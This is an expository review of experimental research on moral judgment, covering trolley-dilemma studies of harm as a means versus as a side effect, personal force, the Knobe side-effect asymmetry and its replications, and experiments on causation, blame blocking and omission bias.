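The wording of the original stories may have created the difference. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) points out that the text of Loop mentions a heavy object on the side track and then reveals that the object is a man, while the text of Man-in-Front never describes the man as an object. When Greene and colleagues removed this difference, they found no significant gap between the two cases. But only 152 people read their version of Loop and 74 read the version with a weight behind the man, so the experiment had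 only about a 30% chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2) at the usual significance threshold.

Fitzpatrick suggests that the original wording could be defended on the grounds that calling the man a heavy object simply makes it clearer that the plan depends on his body. If so, other ways of making this clear should also reduce approval. In 2012 Liao and colleagues wrote a version of Loop that stated that the trolley would go round and kill the five if it didn't hit the bystander. Their participants still generally approved, even when they read this case first. They approved more readily after reading a case like Switch than after one like Footbridge, another sign that judgments of Loop are easy to shift.

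The psychologists Waldmann and Dieterich also found no significant difference between a case like Switch and one with a loop. In their stories, a trolley is heading for a bus carrying ten people, and the agent can divert it towards a bus carrying two. They proposed that people focus on whoever or whatever the agent acts on. Denise and Ned both act on the train, which draws attention to the people in its path, whereas Frank acts on the man he kills. Fitzpatrick objects that an empty bus might have stopped the trolley just as well. If readers assumed this, they would have thought the plan didn't need the two passengers, and even a strict believer in double effect could have judged both cases alike.

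### Three principles in eighteen pairs

A single pair of stories is weak evidence for a general claim. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) used six pairs to compare harm as a means with harm as a side effect. Another six pairs compared harm through physical contact with harm without it, and six compared actions with omissions. The analysis covered 332 people, who each rated all the scenarios on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") through 4 ("permissible") to 7 ("obligatory").

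Three scenarios with a runaway boxcar (a railway goods wagon) show how the pairs changed one feature at a time. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the boxcar's path, where his body slows it and saves five people. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it there. Frank pushes the man off the bridge. Participants rated Dennis's action 0.50 points more permissible than Evan's, although neither touches anyone. They rated Evan's action 1.07 points more permissible than Frank's, although both use the man's body to slow the boxcar.

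All six means pairs showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. Five of the standardized differences were small, between 0.15 and 0.29, but the sixth, for a pair about burning, was 0.70. The contact pairs varied about as much, from 0.07 to 0.62, and one was not significant. The means distinction therefore appears in several plots, but its size depends heavily on the plot.

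Participants also had to explain some of their own judgments. The researchers counted an explanation as adequate if it named any real difference between the two scenarios that could account for the person's answers. By this generous standard, 81% of explanations were adequate when the scenarios contrasted action with omission and 60% when they contrasted physical contact with no contact, but only 32% when they contrasted harm as a means with harm as a side effect. In 22% of the explanations for the means pairs, people said they weren't sure how to justify their answers. In 17%, they denied any moral difference between the cases, even though they had just rated them differently.

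A year later, Hauser and colleagues also found that people had difficulty explaining their judgments. After excluding blank answers and those that added facts to the story, they had 330 people who had judged Switch permissible but not Footbridge. Only 30% of them could name a difference between the cases that explained their answers. For Loop and Man-in-Front, only three of 23 people could. People's explanations are thus a poor guide to whether they distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect when they judge.

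### Personal force

Pushing a man off a bridge involves touching him, standing near him and using one's own strength against him. Greene and colleagues wanted to find out which of these features people object to. They introduced the term "personal force" for cases where the force that directly affects the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. Pushing someone with a pole involves personal force without touch, while shooting someone does not involve personal force because an explosion propels the bullet.

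Their first experiment presented four versions of Footbridge in which Joe uses a workman's body to stop the trolley. Each person read one version and rated how morally acceptable the act was on a nine-point scale.

| How Joe gets the man onto the track | Nearby | Touch | Personal force | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pushes him by hand | yes | yes | yes | 3.89 |
| pushes him with a pole | yes | no | yes | 4.15 |
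| opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | yes | no | no | 5.14 |
| opens a trapdoor from a distance | no | no | no | 5.02 |

Personal force made a significant difference (d = 0.40), but touch and distance did not. The pattern was the same in a story about a speedboat that must lose a passenger to save five swimmers. Participants rated pushing the passenger out by hand at 2.28 out of 7, pushing him out with an oar at 2.33, and accelerating so that he falls off the back at 3.3. Greene and colleagues conclude that personal force explains the effect attributed to contact in the 2006 experiments.

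Greene and colleagues found that personal force still affected moral judgments after they controlled for how well participants expected the plan to work. Without this control, a defender of outcome-only norms could argue that readers don't believe the outcomes are equal. Diverting a train with a switch sounds feasible, but stopping one with a man and a backpack does not, so people may reject pushing because they expect six deaths. The researchers asked participants how likely the plan was to work as described, or to turn out better or worse. Those who expected a worse result did find the act less acceptable.

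Joe uses the man's body in all the footbridge versions, so they don't test whether personal force also matters when the death is a side effect. To test this, Greene and colleagues put Joe on a narrow footbridge with a man standing between him and a switch that would divert the trolley. In one version, Joe runs for the switch and collides with the man, knocking him off the bridge. In the other, Joe has to push him out of the way first. Participants rated the deliberate push 4.98 out of 9 on average. They rated the collision, Loop and the version of Loop with a weight between 5.85 and 6.25, with no significant differences among the three. Participants thus seemed to find knocking a man to his death as a side effect about as acceptable as throwing a switch.

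This result depends on classifying the deliberate push as harm used as a means. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that Joe only needs to get past the man and doesn't use his body for anything. Joe's plan includes the push but not the fall.

They also reanalysed the 19 scenarios in which somebody acts from the 2006 experiments, sorting them by personal force. These are the average ratings on the seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean more permissible.

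| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 | 1.61 |
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 | 0.67 |

The difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect was significant in both rows, but more than twice as large with personal force. Personal force made no significant difference when the harm was a side effect. However, only three scenarios combined personal force with harm as a means.

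### Combining 101 studies

Feltz and May conducted a meta-analysis, pooling 101 studies with 24,058 participants to estimate the effect more precisely than any single study can. They included studies that compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect and asked what the agent should or may do, and left out those that asked only about blame or punishment. Because journals are more likely to publish positive findings, they also appealed for unpublished results and obtained 11 further studies. They found no sign of publication bias in their statistical tests.

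Because the studies measured judgments in different ways, Feltz and May ran three separate analyses. The table gives the effect sizes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Higher numbers mean that people judged harm as a means more severely.

| Type of study | Number | With personal contact | Without personal contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, each person judges one version (d) | 40 | 0.99 (0.79 to 1.2) | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.80) |
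| Ratings, each person judges both (standardized change) | 31 | 0.71 (0.59 to 0.83) | 0.24 (0.05 to 0.42) |
| Categorical answers, such as yes or no (odds ratio) | 30 | about 7 (4.5 to 11.6) | 2.18 (1.1 to 4.2) |

The odds ratio of about 7 comes from the confidence interval and test statistic for those studies, because the estimate Feltz and May print lies outside that interval and is probably a misprint.

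If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.99 means the average reader of the means version judges the act more severely than about 84% of those who read the side-effect version. For a d of 0.41, the figure is about 66%. An odds ratio of 2.18 would turn 56% approval of Loop into about 73% approval of Man-in-Front, which is almost exactly what Hauser and colleagues found.

The effect without contact is statistically significant in all three analyses, but two of the intervals nearly include no effect, so its true size is uncertain. Results also varied far more between studies than chance would produce, even though Feltz and May gave larger studies more weight. A single average leaves out much of this variation, as one would expect from the six plots of 2006.

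The comparison between the two columns also can't establish that contact strengthens the means distinction itself. Feltz and May counted a study as involving contact if the agent touched the victim in the means version but not in the side-effect version, as in Footbridge and Switch, so the figures with contact combine the effect of touching the victim with the effect of using the victim as a means. These studies would show a larger effect than studies without contact even if touching or pushing somebody simply made any act look worse by a fixed amount. Greene and colleagues varied force and the victim's role separately, which makes their evidence more relevant to this question, though they used far fewer stories.

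### Three readings of the result

Feltz and May reject the most sceptical conclusion, that people don't care about the means distinction at all, because the effect doesn't vanish when nobody touches the victim. They think some studies failed to find it because their samples were small. Their results don't explain why the effect is so much smaller without contact.

People may simply judge harm as a means to be a little worse than harm as a side effect, and object to pushing for separate reasons. This would fit Mikhail's theory of moral grammar. He argues that people unconsciously analyse an action into goals, means and side effects and apply something like the principle of double effect, much as speakers of a language can recognize an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks. He suggests that the principle may be innate, because children would find it hard to work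 out from the examples they encounter. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, defend a similar view, that all humans have a moral faculty that judges actions by their causes and consequences. They model their research on Noam Chomsky's linguistics and trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls.

Few people can explain their judgments, which fits this theory well but is weak evidence for an innate rule, because people could also be unable to state a rule they had learned, or could be reacting to something else. A small effect fits the theory less well, since a basic rule of moral grammar should not depend so much on whether somebody pushes.

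Another possibility is that people do care about harm as a means but often fail to notice it. Physical contact, such as a shove, might help them notice that Frank is using the man, without being what they object to. Feltz and May consider this compatible with their data, but they add that defenders of double effect have not usually thought the distinction between means and side effect hard to notice.

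The remaining reading is that people respond mainly to the combination of personal contact and harm as a means. Joshua Greene attributes this to an automatic emotional alarm that responds to typical acts of violence. In his account, the alarm monitors the chain of events leading from an action to its goal and reacts to harm within that chain, but does not react to side effects. The deaths in Switch and Man-in-Front therefore don't set it off. Pushing makes the alarm much stronger, and a slower process of reasoning compares the numbers of lives. If Greene is right, the distinction between means and side effects reflects a limitation of the alarm and does not independently support double effect as a moral principle.

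In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) calls the theory of personal force and means only an approximate solution. He accepts that the means distinction has weak effects even without personal force. The theory also doesn't explain why people find dropping a man through a trapdoor less acceptable than diverting a trolley into him in the Loop case, since both use his body and neither requires a push. People also dislike firing a fake gun at somebody, although pulling a trigger is more like pressing a switch than pushing.

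Non-violent stories can help decide between these readings. Feltz and May describe a case where spilled bleach is flowing towards five rare books. Someone can save them by diverting the bleach, which ruins another book as a side effect, or by using that other book to block it. Neither act should trigger an alarm for violence, whereas a general rule about means should lead people to condemn the second more strongly. Some studies of property damage and financial loss find a difference, which counts against a pure violence alarm, but Feltz and May had too few such studies to analyse separately.

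Greene has also described a case in which the agent applies no direct force to the victim, but the plan still depends on him. One trolley is about to kill five workers. The agent can divert a second trolley into a man standing beside an alarm button, and the collision will set off the alarm and cut the power to both trolleys. A strong majority approved of diverting it. This counts against the view that people readily condemn any harmful use of a person. But without a matching version in which the man's death is a side effect, the case can't show whether the distinction between means and side effect makes a small difference.

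Researchers could also test whether people overlook the means distinction by asking each participant whether the agent's plan would still have worked without the victim, then comparing judgments among those who answered correctly. If contact mainly directs attention to the distinction, it should make correct answers more common and have much less effect on the judgments of people who answer correctly. Liao and colleagues' version of Loop is already some evidence against the idea that people overlook the distinction, because it stated the victim's role explicitly and people still approved.

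Personal force and the victim's role might affect moral judgment independently, or people might react specially to the combination. To find out which, researchers would need to vary the two factors separately across many different plots. If the effects are independent, the difference between judgments of harm as a means and harm as a side effect should be about as large with personal force as without it. Greene and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that it isn't, but the test would need many more stories than their 19 and enough participants to detect small effects.

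Such a study should also report how individuals answer, because an average can hide disagreement. Feltz and May point out that an overall d of about 0.5 could arise if half of people drew a sharp distinction between means and side effects (d = 1) and the other half drew none. In that case, no single answer would describe how strongly people care about the distinction.

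## The side-effect asymmetry: experiments on what counts as intentional

In Switch, Denise foresees a death she isn't trying to cause. Most people say she may turn the train, but that doesn't settle whether she kills the person intentionally, and philosophers disagreed about such cases. On Alfred Mele's analysis, people never bring about side effects intentionally, but on Michael Bratman's they sometimes do. For *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) asked people in a Manhattan park about a similar problem and found that their answers depended on whether the side effect was good or bad.

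The 78 participants each read one of two versions of a story. In one, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment as expected. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either. 82% of those who read about the harm said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the help said he helped it intentionally.

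Knobe then gave 42 people a military story to test whether the result was specific to companies and pollution. A lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill sends a squad to the top. In one version he knows the move will put the soldiers in the enemy's line of fire, and in the other he knows it will take them out of it. In the first version, 77% said he intentionally put the soldiers in danger, while in the second, 30% said he intentionally took them out of it. The tendency to call bad foreseen side effects intentional and good ones unintentional is known as the side-effect asymmetry, or Knobe effect.

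The result matters because many theories of moral judgment assume that people work out what the agent believed and wanted, and then use the answer to decide how much blame the agent deserves. If the badness of an effect helps determine whether people see it as intentional, moral evaluation begins before they have judged intent. Experiments that state the agent's beliefs and desires, as the welding story does, are fairly safe from this problem. It is more serious for studies that ask participants how intentional an act was and then control for their answers, because those answers may include part of the evaluation that the researchers want to explain.

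Across Knobe's two experiments, people blamed the chairman for the harm more than they praised him for the help, with blame averaging 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6 and praise 1.4. This isn't surprising, since the outcomes differ and so do his beliefs about what will happen. The puzzle is why people are more likely to call the harm intentional than the help, when he isn't trying to affect the environment in either version.

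### Replications in Germany, Iran and elsewhere

In 2018 Klein, Vianello and colleagues, in *Many Labs 2*, repeated 28 published findings, testing each on about half of 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the 28, including the chairman experiment, held up by the usual standard of statistical significance. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists the replication's effect as d = 1.75, compared with 1.45 in the original. Across all 28 findings, *Many Labs 2* found little difference between Western, industrialized samples and others.

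Most earlier replications used whoever was easy to recruit, often students. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put a shortened German version of the chairman story into a national household survey and analysed answers from a random sample of 2,295 people, representative of Germany. They found that 90.5% called the harm intentional and 92.5% said the help was not intentional. No earlier study of the chairman story had found a higher figure for the harm.

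The gap between harm and help was about 20 percentage points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among other Germans, and about 11 points wider among managers. The researchers did not correct for testing many characteristics at once, and they offer these differences as hypotheses for later studies. Even in the group with the weakest asymmetry, religious immigrant fathers of young children, their model predicted that 71% would call the harm intentional and 43% would call the help intentional.

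Rasouli Manesh (2025), in *Examining the reliability of Knobe effect*, reports that the asymmetry did not replicate in Iran. The study used sixteen stories in which a colonel at the front chooses a battle plan. His deputy says that the plan will also bring a medal or disgrace to the colonel or his comrades, and the colonel answers that he doesn't care. The stories combined these four side effects with four aims for the colonel (to survive, to die, to save his comrades or to kill the enemy). A separate group of 26 university students read each story.

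The statistical tests in the Iranian study don't support its conclusion. They show that the students' answers differ from Knobe's 82% and 23%, but they don't compare harm with help. By Rasouli Manesh's counts, 105 of 208 students called the harm intentional and 73 of 208 called the help intentional. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p is about 0.002). Each story about disgrace also has a counterpart about a medal, with the same aim and recipient. In seven of these eight pairs, more students called the disgrace intentional than the medal, and the eighth was a tie. The Iranian data therefore contain the asymmetry, but in a much weaker form.

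| Study | People | Called the harm intentional | Called the help intentional | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe, chairman | 78 | 82% | 23% | about 15 |
| Knobe, lieutenant | 42 | 77% | 30% | about 8 |
| Schmidt-Petri and colleagues, chairman | 2,295 | 90.5% | 7.5% | about 116 |
| Rasouli Manesh, colonel | 416 | 50% | 35% | about 1.9 |

The German and Iranian studies differ in too many ways to show that Iranians and Germans think differently. The German survey is excellent evidence of how a whole population answers one story, but it used only that story. The Iranian study varied the story but tested only students. Its side effects also differ from pollution, because half of them fall on the colonel himself, and losing one's own honour is not clearly a wrong to anyone. Medals and disgrace both come from other people, which may make them seem less like something the colonel did. A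 fair comparison would give the same participants both the chairman story and the colonel story, in both countries.

Experiments with other stories suggest that the asymmetry is general, although its size in the chairman story is not typical. In two experiments at English universities, 78 and then 52 psychology students each read 24 stories about people at work whose decisions had foreseen side effects. The characters said that they were not able to be concerned with the side effect, which sounds less callous than not caring. Participants still rated the harmful effects as more intentional than the helpful ones. In the second experiment, they also rated harm to sympathetic recipients, such as disabled children, as more intentional than harm to unsympathetic ones, such as imprisoned murderers. They rated help as more intentional when it went to unsympathetic recipients, which suggests that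 people see benefits to the wrong recipients as bad side effects.

### Is the chairman really indifferent?

Readers may think that the chairman wants to harm the environment, at least a little, which would explain their answers without changing the traditional view of intent. Lymer and Blomberg (2019), in *Experimental Philosophy, Ethnomethodology, and Intentional Action*, argue that Knobe's abstract summary of the case, in which the chairman doesn't care about some effect x, differs significantly from the story that participants read. In the story, a colleague has just mentioned the harm, and the chairman dismisses it. The wording also differs between the harm and help versions of the story. In the first, the programme will raise profits "but" harm the environment, while in the second it will raise profits "and" help the environment.

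The chairman's apparent attitude makes a large difference. Hindriks reports in *Normativity in Action* that when Guglielmo and Malle had the head of the company call the harm unfortunate, the proportion of people who thought it intentional fell from 87% to 40%. People also attribute to the original chairman some desire to harm the environment, but not a desire to help it.

To test whether desire fully explains the asymmetry, Guglielmo and Malle wrote a version in which the chairman is delighted to help the environment. Participants rated his desire to help (3.67) about as high as others rated the original chairman's desire to harm (3.55). Cova reports in *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument* that 56% called the help intentional, compared with 87% for the harm. Matching the desires raised the figure for help well above Knobe's 23%, but it was still 31 points below the figure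 for harm.

Cova, Lantian and Boudesseul (2016), in *Can the Knobe Effect Be Explained Away?*, addressed this objection and another, that participants' answers don't accurately reflect what they think. They too found an asymmetry after matching the agent's attitudes across versions. In a mediation analysis, the asymmetry was statistically explained by participants' views of what attitude the agent ought to have. They concluded that moral evaluations can shape judgments of intent. The analysis doesn't establish the order in which participants made these judgments, but the matched versions make it hard to attribute the whole asymmetry to perceived desire.

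Knobe's own explanation, developed with Dean Pettit, is that people compare the agent's attitude with the one they expect, on a scale from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. People expect a decent person to oppose harming the environment, so the chairman's indifference is more favourable to the harm than they expect, and they judge the harm intentional. They expect a decent person to favour helping the environment, so the same indifference is less favourable than they expect, and they judge the help unintentional. Regret is closer to the expected attitude towards harm, which would explain why it lowers the figure so much.

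The account also covers words other than "intentionally". People are more willing to say that the chairman decided to harm the environment than that he decided to help it. Researchers have also found the asymmetry with non-moral norms (legal, aesthetic and conventional), and norms affect judgments of causation as well. Knobe takes this breadth as evidence for a single explanation. Hindriks replies that words about an agent's mind and words about causes may need different explanations, because only the former describe how the agent was thinking.

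### Accepted costs and ignored reasons

Edouard Machery proposed that people call a side effect intentional when they see it as a cost the agent knowingly accepts to gain a benefit. On this view, people see harm to the environment as such a cost and help as a bonus. This would explain why an asymmetry also appears in cases with no moral stakes. Rasouli Manesh describes a story in which someone pays extra for the ice cream he wants. People call the extra payment intentional, but they don't say the same of a benefit that comes free with a purchase.

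Knobe and Gabriel Mendlow devised a case to test explanations of this kind. A terrorist learns that someone has planted a bomb in a nightclub full of Americans, and he is glad, because he thinks Americans are evil. Then he discovers that his only son is inside. He can save his son only by defusing the bomb, which will save the Americans too. He thinks saving them is wrong, but he defuses the bomb. The terrorist sees the Americans' survival as a bad result that he accepts to save his son, yet when Cova tested the case, only 23% of participants said that he saved the Americans intentionally.

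This is strong evidence against the cost account if the account concerns what the agent sees as a cost. Machery's proposal is ambiguous, and it may instead concern what the participants see as a cost. Most participants presumably think it is good that the Americans survive, so on that reading they had no reason to call the rescue intentional. But that reading makes intent depend on the observer's values, much as Knobe's account does.

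Hindriks tries to explain the asymmetry without appealing to the observer's values. On this account, people call a side effect intentional when the agent knows it is a reason against acting and ignores that reason. The chairman should know that harming the environment counts against the programme, and he disregards it. In the help version, he has no such reason to disregard. The terrorist believes he has a reason not to save the Americans, but he weighs it before he acts, so Hindriks's account correctly predicts that most people won't call the rescue intentional.

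Hindriks's account can also explain why indifference to a side effect is not enough for people to call it intentional. In a story by the philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer, a hunter knows that his shot will scare away an eagle and doesn't care, but only 35% of people say that he scares it away intentionally. Hindriks's account can explain this because scaring an eagle is only a weak reason not to shoot. But Knobe's account makes the same prediction, because people don't expect the hunter to have strong feelings about the eagle. Cova ran two new studies to test Hindriks's account and concluded that it should be rejected, although its central idea, that intent depends on how agents themselves evaluate what they do, could form part of a better theory.

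### The wish to blame and the wording of the question

Other researchers regard the asymmetry as a bias. Mark Alicke and Nadelhoffer have argued that people want to blame the chairman and call the harm intentional to justify blaming him. In Knobe's experiments, people who assigned more blame or praise were more likely to call the effect intentional (r = .53). *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non Autistic* cites research in which arousing people's emotions made them more likely to call bad side effects intentional, and research that found a weaker asymmetry in people who have difficulty identifying their own emotions. The order of the questions may also contribute, because both Knobe and Schmidt-Petri's team asked about blame before intent.

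A correlation can't show that blame comes first, since people may blame the chairman because they think he acted intentionally. Hindriks cites work by Sripada and Konrath as evidence that blame does not mediate the effect. If the asymmetry were a lapse of judgment, it should shrink when people have a chance to correct themselves. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (*Mind & Language*, 2026) tested this idea, mainly for the parallel asymmetry in judgments of knowledge. In three studies, the researchers showed people the harm and help cases together, measured how reflective they were, and explained both asymmetries to them. The researchers present the results as a challenge to the view that the asymmetries are errors.

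The wording of the question might also create the effect. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally because a plain "no" would seem to excuse him. If so, people who can condemn him in some other way should stop calling the harm intentional. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported evidence for this in 2021. They asked participants to rate a statement that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally but did so knowingly, is morally responsible and should be blamed. Participants agreed with it about as much as readers of the help version agreed that he didn't help the environment intentionally.

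In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler suspected that participants had agreed with a statement denying intent because it went on to condemn the chairman. They asked 67 people to rank four statements, which covered every combination of intentional or not and responsible or not. People could therefore blame the chairman without calling the harm intentional, but 52% ranked "intentional and responsible" first, while 21% ranked "not intentional but responsible" first.

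In another experiment, 250 people rated either one of the four statements or all of them. If the wording account were right, agreement with "intentional and responsible" should have fallen when people could see the alternatives, but it barely changed. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that Lindauer and Southwood's result is an artefact of the method and that the asymmetry is not.

The ranking experiment nevertheless suggests that a yes-or-no question exaggerates how firmly people hold the view. About a third of its participants ranked "not intentional but responsible" above "intentional and responsible", whereas fewer than a tenth of the Germans denied that the harm was intentional. The samples differ, since the ranking study used Americans and Canadians who had volunteered for a free personality test. But some people who answer "yes" would probably accept a more exact description if offered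 one.

### The same asymmetry in judgments of knowledge

In 2010 James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter instead asked people whether the chairman knew that the programme would harm the environment or, in the other version, help it. The vice-president tells him so in both versions, and nothing suggests that he doubts it. People still attributed knowledge to him more strongly in the harm version (d = 0.74).

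Maćkiewicz, Kuś and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Side-Effect Effect*, pooled 98 comparisons with 12,568 respondents and found an average effect on judgments of knowledge of d = 0.64 (95% CI 0.55 to 0.72). Small studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.52. Another check found no evidence of selective reporting. The 16 experiments closest to the original gave a larger effect of 0.85, or 0.66 after correction. Knobe's original effect on "intentionally", converted the same way, was 1.53, so the asymmetry for knowledge seems considerably smaller, although no comparable meta-analysis exists for intent.

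The effect also varied a great deal. The spread estimated by Maćkiewicz and colleagues implies that the true effect in a new experiment could be anywhere from about zero to 1.3. The effect was smaller for non-moral norms and when the question was about an onlooker's knowledge (d = 0.31). The language, the phrasing of the question, and telling readers that the side effect was unlikely made no detectable difference.

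That last result is strange if people are using "know" strictly, because an unlikely event is hard to know about in advance. Mark Alfano and colleagues proposed that people assume, as a rule of thumb, that someone about to break a norm has formed a belief about it. *The Doxastic Heuristic and the Consequence Account of the Epistemic Side-Effect Effect* argues that this proposal has difficulty explaining cases where people attribute knowledge of a harm that is improbable or never happens. Nobody can know that something will happen if it doesn't. Participants may therefore be answering a slightly different question, such as whether the chairman knew of the danger, and the help version involves no danger.

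### Blame without the word "intentionally"

The German survey shows how closely blame depends on what people call intentional. The table gives the average blame or praise on a scale from 1 (none) to 6, grouped by whether participants thought the chairman had acted intentionally.

| Did he do it intentionally? | Blame for the harm | Praise for the help |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5.34 (1,042 people) | 3.90 (86 people) |
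| No | 3.70 (110 people) | 2.32 (1,057 people) |

People who denied that the harm was intentional still gave the chairman a fair amount of blame, presumably for what he knew and disregarded. Among people who gave the same answer about intent, blame exceeded praise by about 1.4 points, roughly half of the overall gap of 2.7, so the answer about intent can't account for that half. This comparison is only a rough guide. Participants were randomly assigned to read about harm or help, but they decided what to call intentional, and those who gave the unusual answer may differ from the rest in other ways.

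None of these participants had to say whether starting the programme was wrong or permissible. Knobe's surveys concern the use of the word "intentional", and Knobe warns that ordinary language does not settle which acts are intentional. McGuire, in *Three Ambiguities in the Knobe Effect*, also questions whether the answers show how people use the word in ordinary life or only how they respond to thought experiments. The word clearly doesn't track the distinction between means and side effects that affects judgments of permissibility, because most people apply it to a harm that plays no part in the chairman's plan. A norm that made blame depend on whether people call a harm "intentional" could therefore count the badness of the harm twice. Assessing separately what the agent expected, wanted and planned would reduce that risk.

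## Experiments on causal responsibility for harm

In the first experiments with the welding story, either Jenny burned her partner or nobody got burned, so Cushman couldn't separate the effect of a burn occurring from the effect of Jenny causing it. He separated them in a third experiment, in which the partner's hand always gets burned. In half of the versions, Jenny's welding causes the burn. In the others, the partner lets go in time but then picks up a different piece of hot metal. Jenny's beliefs and desires varied as before. The table shows how much of the variability each factor explained, with the outcome's share in the earlier experiments for comparison.

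| Question | Belief | Desire | Whether Jenny caused the burn | Outcome, earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 64% | 18% | 6% | 3% |
| Blame | 25% | 3% | 56% | 22% |
| Punishment | 36% | 10% | 36% | 20% |

Causation explained more than half of the variability in blame but very little of the variability in wrongness. Every version ends with the same burn, so an outcome-only norm could explain none of the variability in answers to any of the questions. A trace-based norm could explain some of it, because a film would show which piece of metal burned the partner.

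The experiment also showed that when Jenny tried to burn her partner and failed, participants blamed her less if he then burned himself on something else than if he escaped unhurt. Her action and intention were the same in both cases, and her partner was worse off in the one where she was blamed less.

Cushman tested this again with a story about two runners. Brown is sure that his rival, Smith, is fatally allergic to poppy seeds, and sprinkles some on Smith's salad at a banquet. Smith has no such allergy. In one version, he finishes the salad and is fine. In the other, the salad already contains hazelnuts, to which he is fatally allergic, and he dies. Each participant read one version and chose a prison sentence for Brown, from none to life.

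| Sample | No prison when Smith lives | No prison when Smith dies from the hazelnuts |
|---|---|---|
| First (200 people per version) | 19.5% | 34.5% |
| Second (100 people per version) | 16% | 45% |

Participants were about two to three times as likely to let Brown off when Smith died as when he survived. If people judged only by outcomes and counted a death as worse than no death, the difference would run the other way.

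Cushman calls the effect blame blocking. In his two-process model, when Smith dies, people look for the cause and identify the hazelnuts, and some then clear Brown without considering what he was trying to do. When Smith survives, there is no harm to explain, so people judge Brown by his intentions.

Two details of the experiments count against the simpler explanation that a second culprit draws blame away from the first. Nobody is to blame for the hazelnuts. In the welding story, the partner's other burn reduced ratings of wrongness only slightly, whereas a distracting second cause should have reduced them as much as it reduced blame.

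The evidence for blame blocking is limited. Participants who sent Brown to prison chose similar sentences in both versions, and the overall difference in sentences in the first sample was not statistically significant (p = .11). The runner experiment also used only one pair of texts. At one point, the printed hazelnut version describes Brown as having the hazelnut allergy, apparently by mistake, which could have confused participants if the error appeared in the experiment.

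### Acts and omissions

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm through inaction less severely than equal harm through action. In 1991, Spranca, Minsk and Baron asked people to compare the two. Cushman and Young (2011) report in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations* that participants who thought the person who acted was morally worse were also more likely to say that this person did more to cause the harm. Most of them gave the causal difference as the reason for their moral judgment.

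*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 49 effects from 21 samples, found an average difference between acts and omissions of g = 0.45 (95% CI 0.14 to 0.77), where g is d corrected for small samples. The effect was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. Some tests for publication bias suggested that the literature overstates the effect.

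The explanations people gave in 1991 don't establish why they judge acts more harshly than omissions, because they may have condemned the act for some other reason and then called it more of a cause. To rule this out, Cushman and Young used stories in which nothing morally important happens.

In one moral pair, Ed is rushing five sick people to hospital with a cord hanging out of his car. He doesn't slow down, and the cord knocks a resting rock climber off a cliff. Jack is on the same errand when he passes a climber who is about to fall. The climber could grab Jack's cord if Jack slowed down, but Jack drives on. In the matching non-moral pair, the drivers are hurrying to the theatre, and a rock falls instead of a climber.

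Twenty people rated the moral stories, which were the same 18 pairs used in the 2006 experiments on trolley-like dilemmas. Another 20 rated the non-moral stories. Both groups used seven-point scales to rate how much the agent caused the event and how much the agent intended it. The table gives the difference in ratings between the two stories in a pair, averaged over the six pairs for each contrast. A positive number means participants gave a higher rating to the story with the act, the means or the contact.

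| Contrast | Caused, moral | Caused, non-moral | Intended, moral | Intended, non-moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act and omission | 1.93 | 1.99 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Means and side effect | 0.56 | −0.05 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Contact and no contact | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.70 | −0.05 |

In the moral stories, every contrast affected ratings of both causation and intention. In the stories without moral stakes, acts still seemed far more causal than omissions, and somewhat more intended. Means seemed more intended than side effects but no more causal. Contact made no significant difference to either rating, although 20 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

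Cushman and Young conclude that people don't need a special moral rule to judge harmful acts worse than harmful omissions, or harm used as a means worse than harm as a side effect. People already see acts as stronger causes than omissions and means as more fully intended than side effects, and they apply these perceptions when somebody gets hurt. This account rivals the theory of moral grammar, which builds such distinctions into moral judgment itself. With physical contact, people probably condemn the contact first, and that condemnation then affects how they judge cause and intent.

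Two further experiments tested whether omissions seem less wrong than acts because they seem less causal. In the first, 500 people judged the wrongness of crimes such as a burglar's escape from a policeman. The burglar knocks over a barrel or lets it fall, and it hits a bystander. In other versions, the burglar means to hurt the bystander but fails, or hurts the bystander by accident. If perceived causation explains the difference between acts and omissions, that difference should persist in accidents and disappear in failed attempts, where no one causes harm. The difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect depends on intent, so it should disappear in accidents and persist in failed attempts.

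| How much more wrong people judged | Accidents | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| acts than omissions | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| means than side effects | −0.39 | 0.67 |

The pattern fits both predictions, but the differences are small for a seven-point scale. The overall pattern was statistically significant only when Cushman and Young left out the successful crimes.

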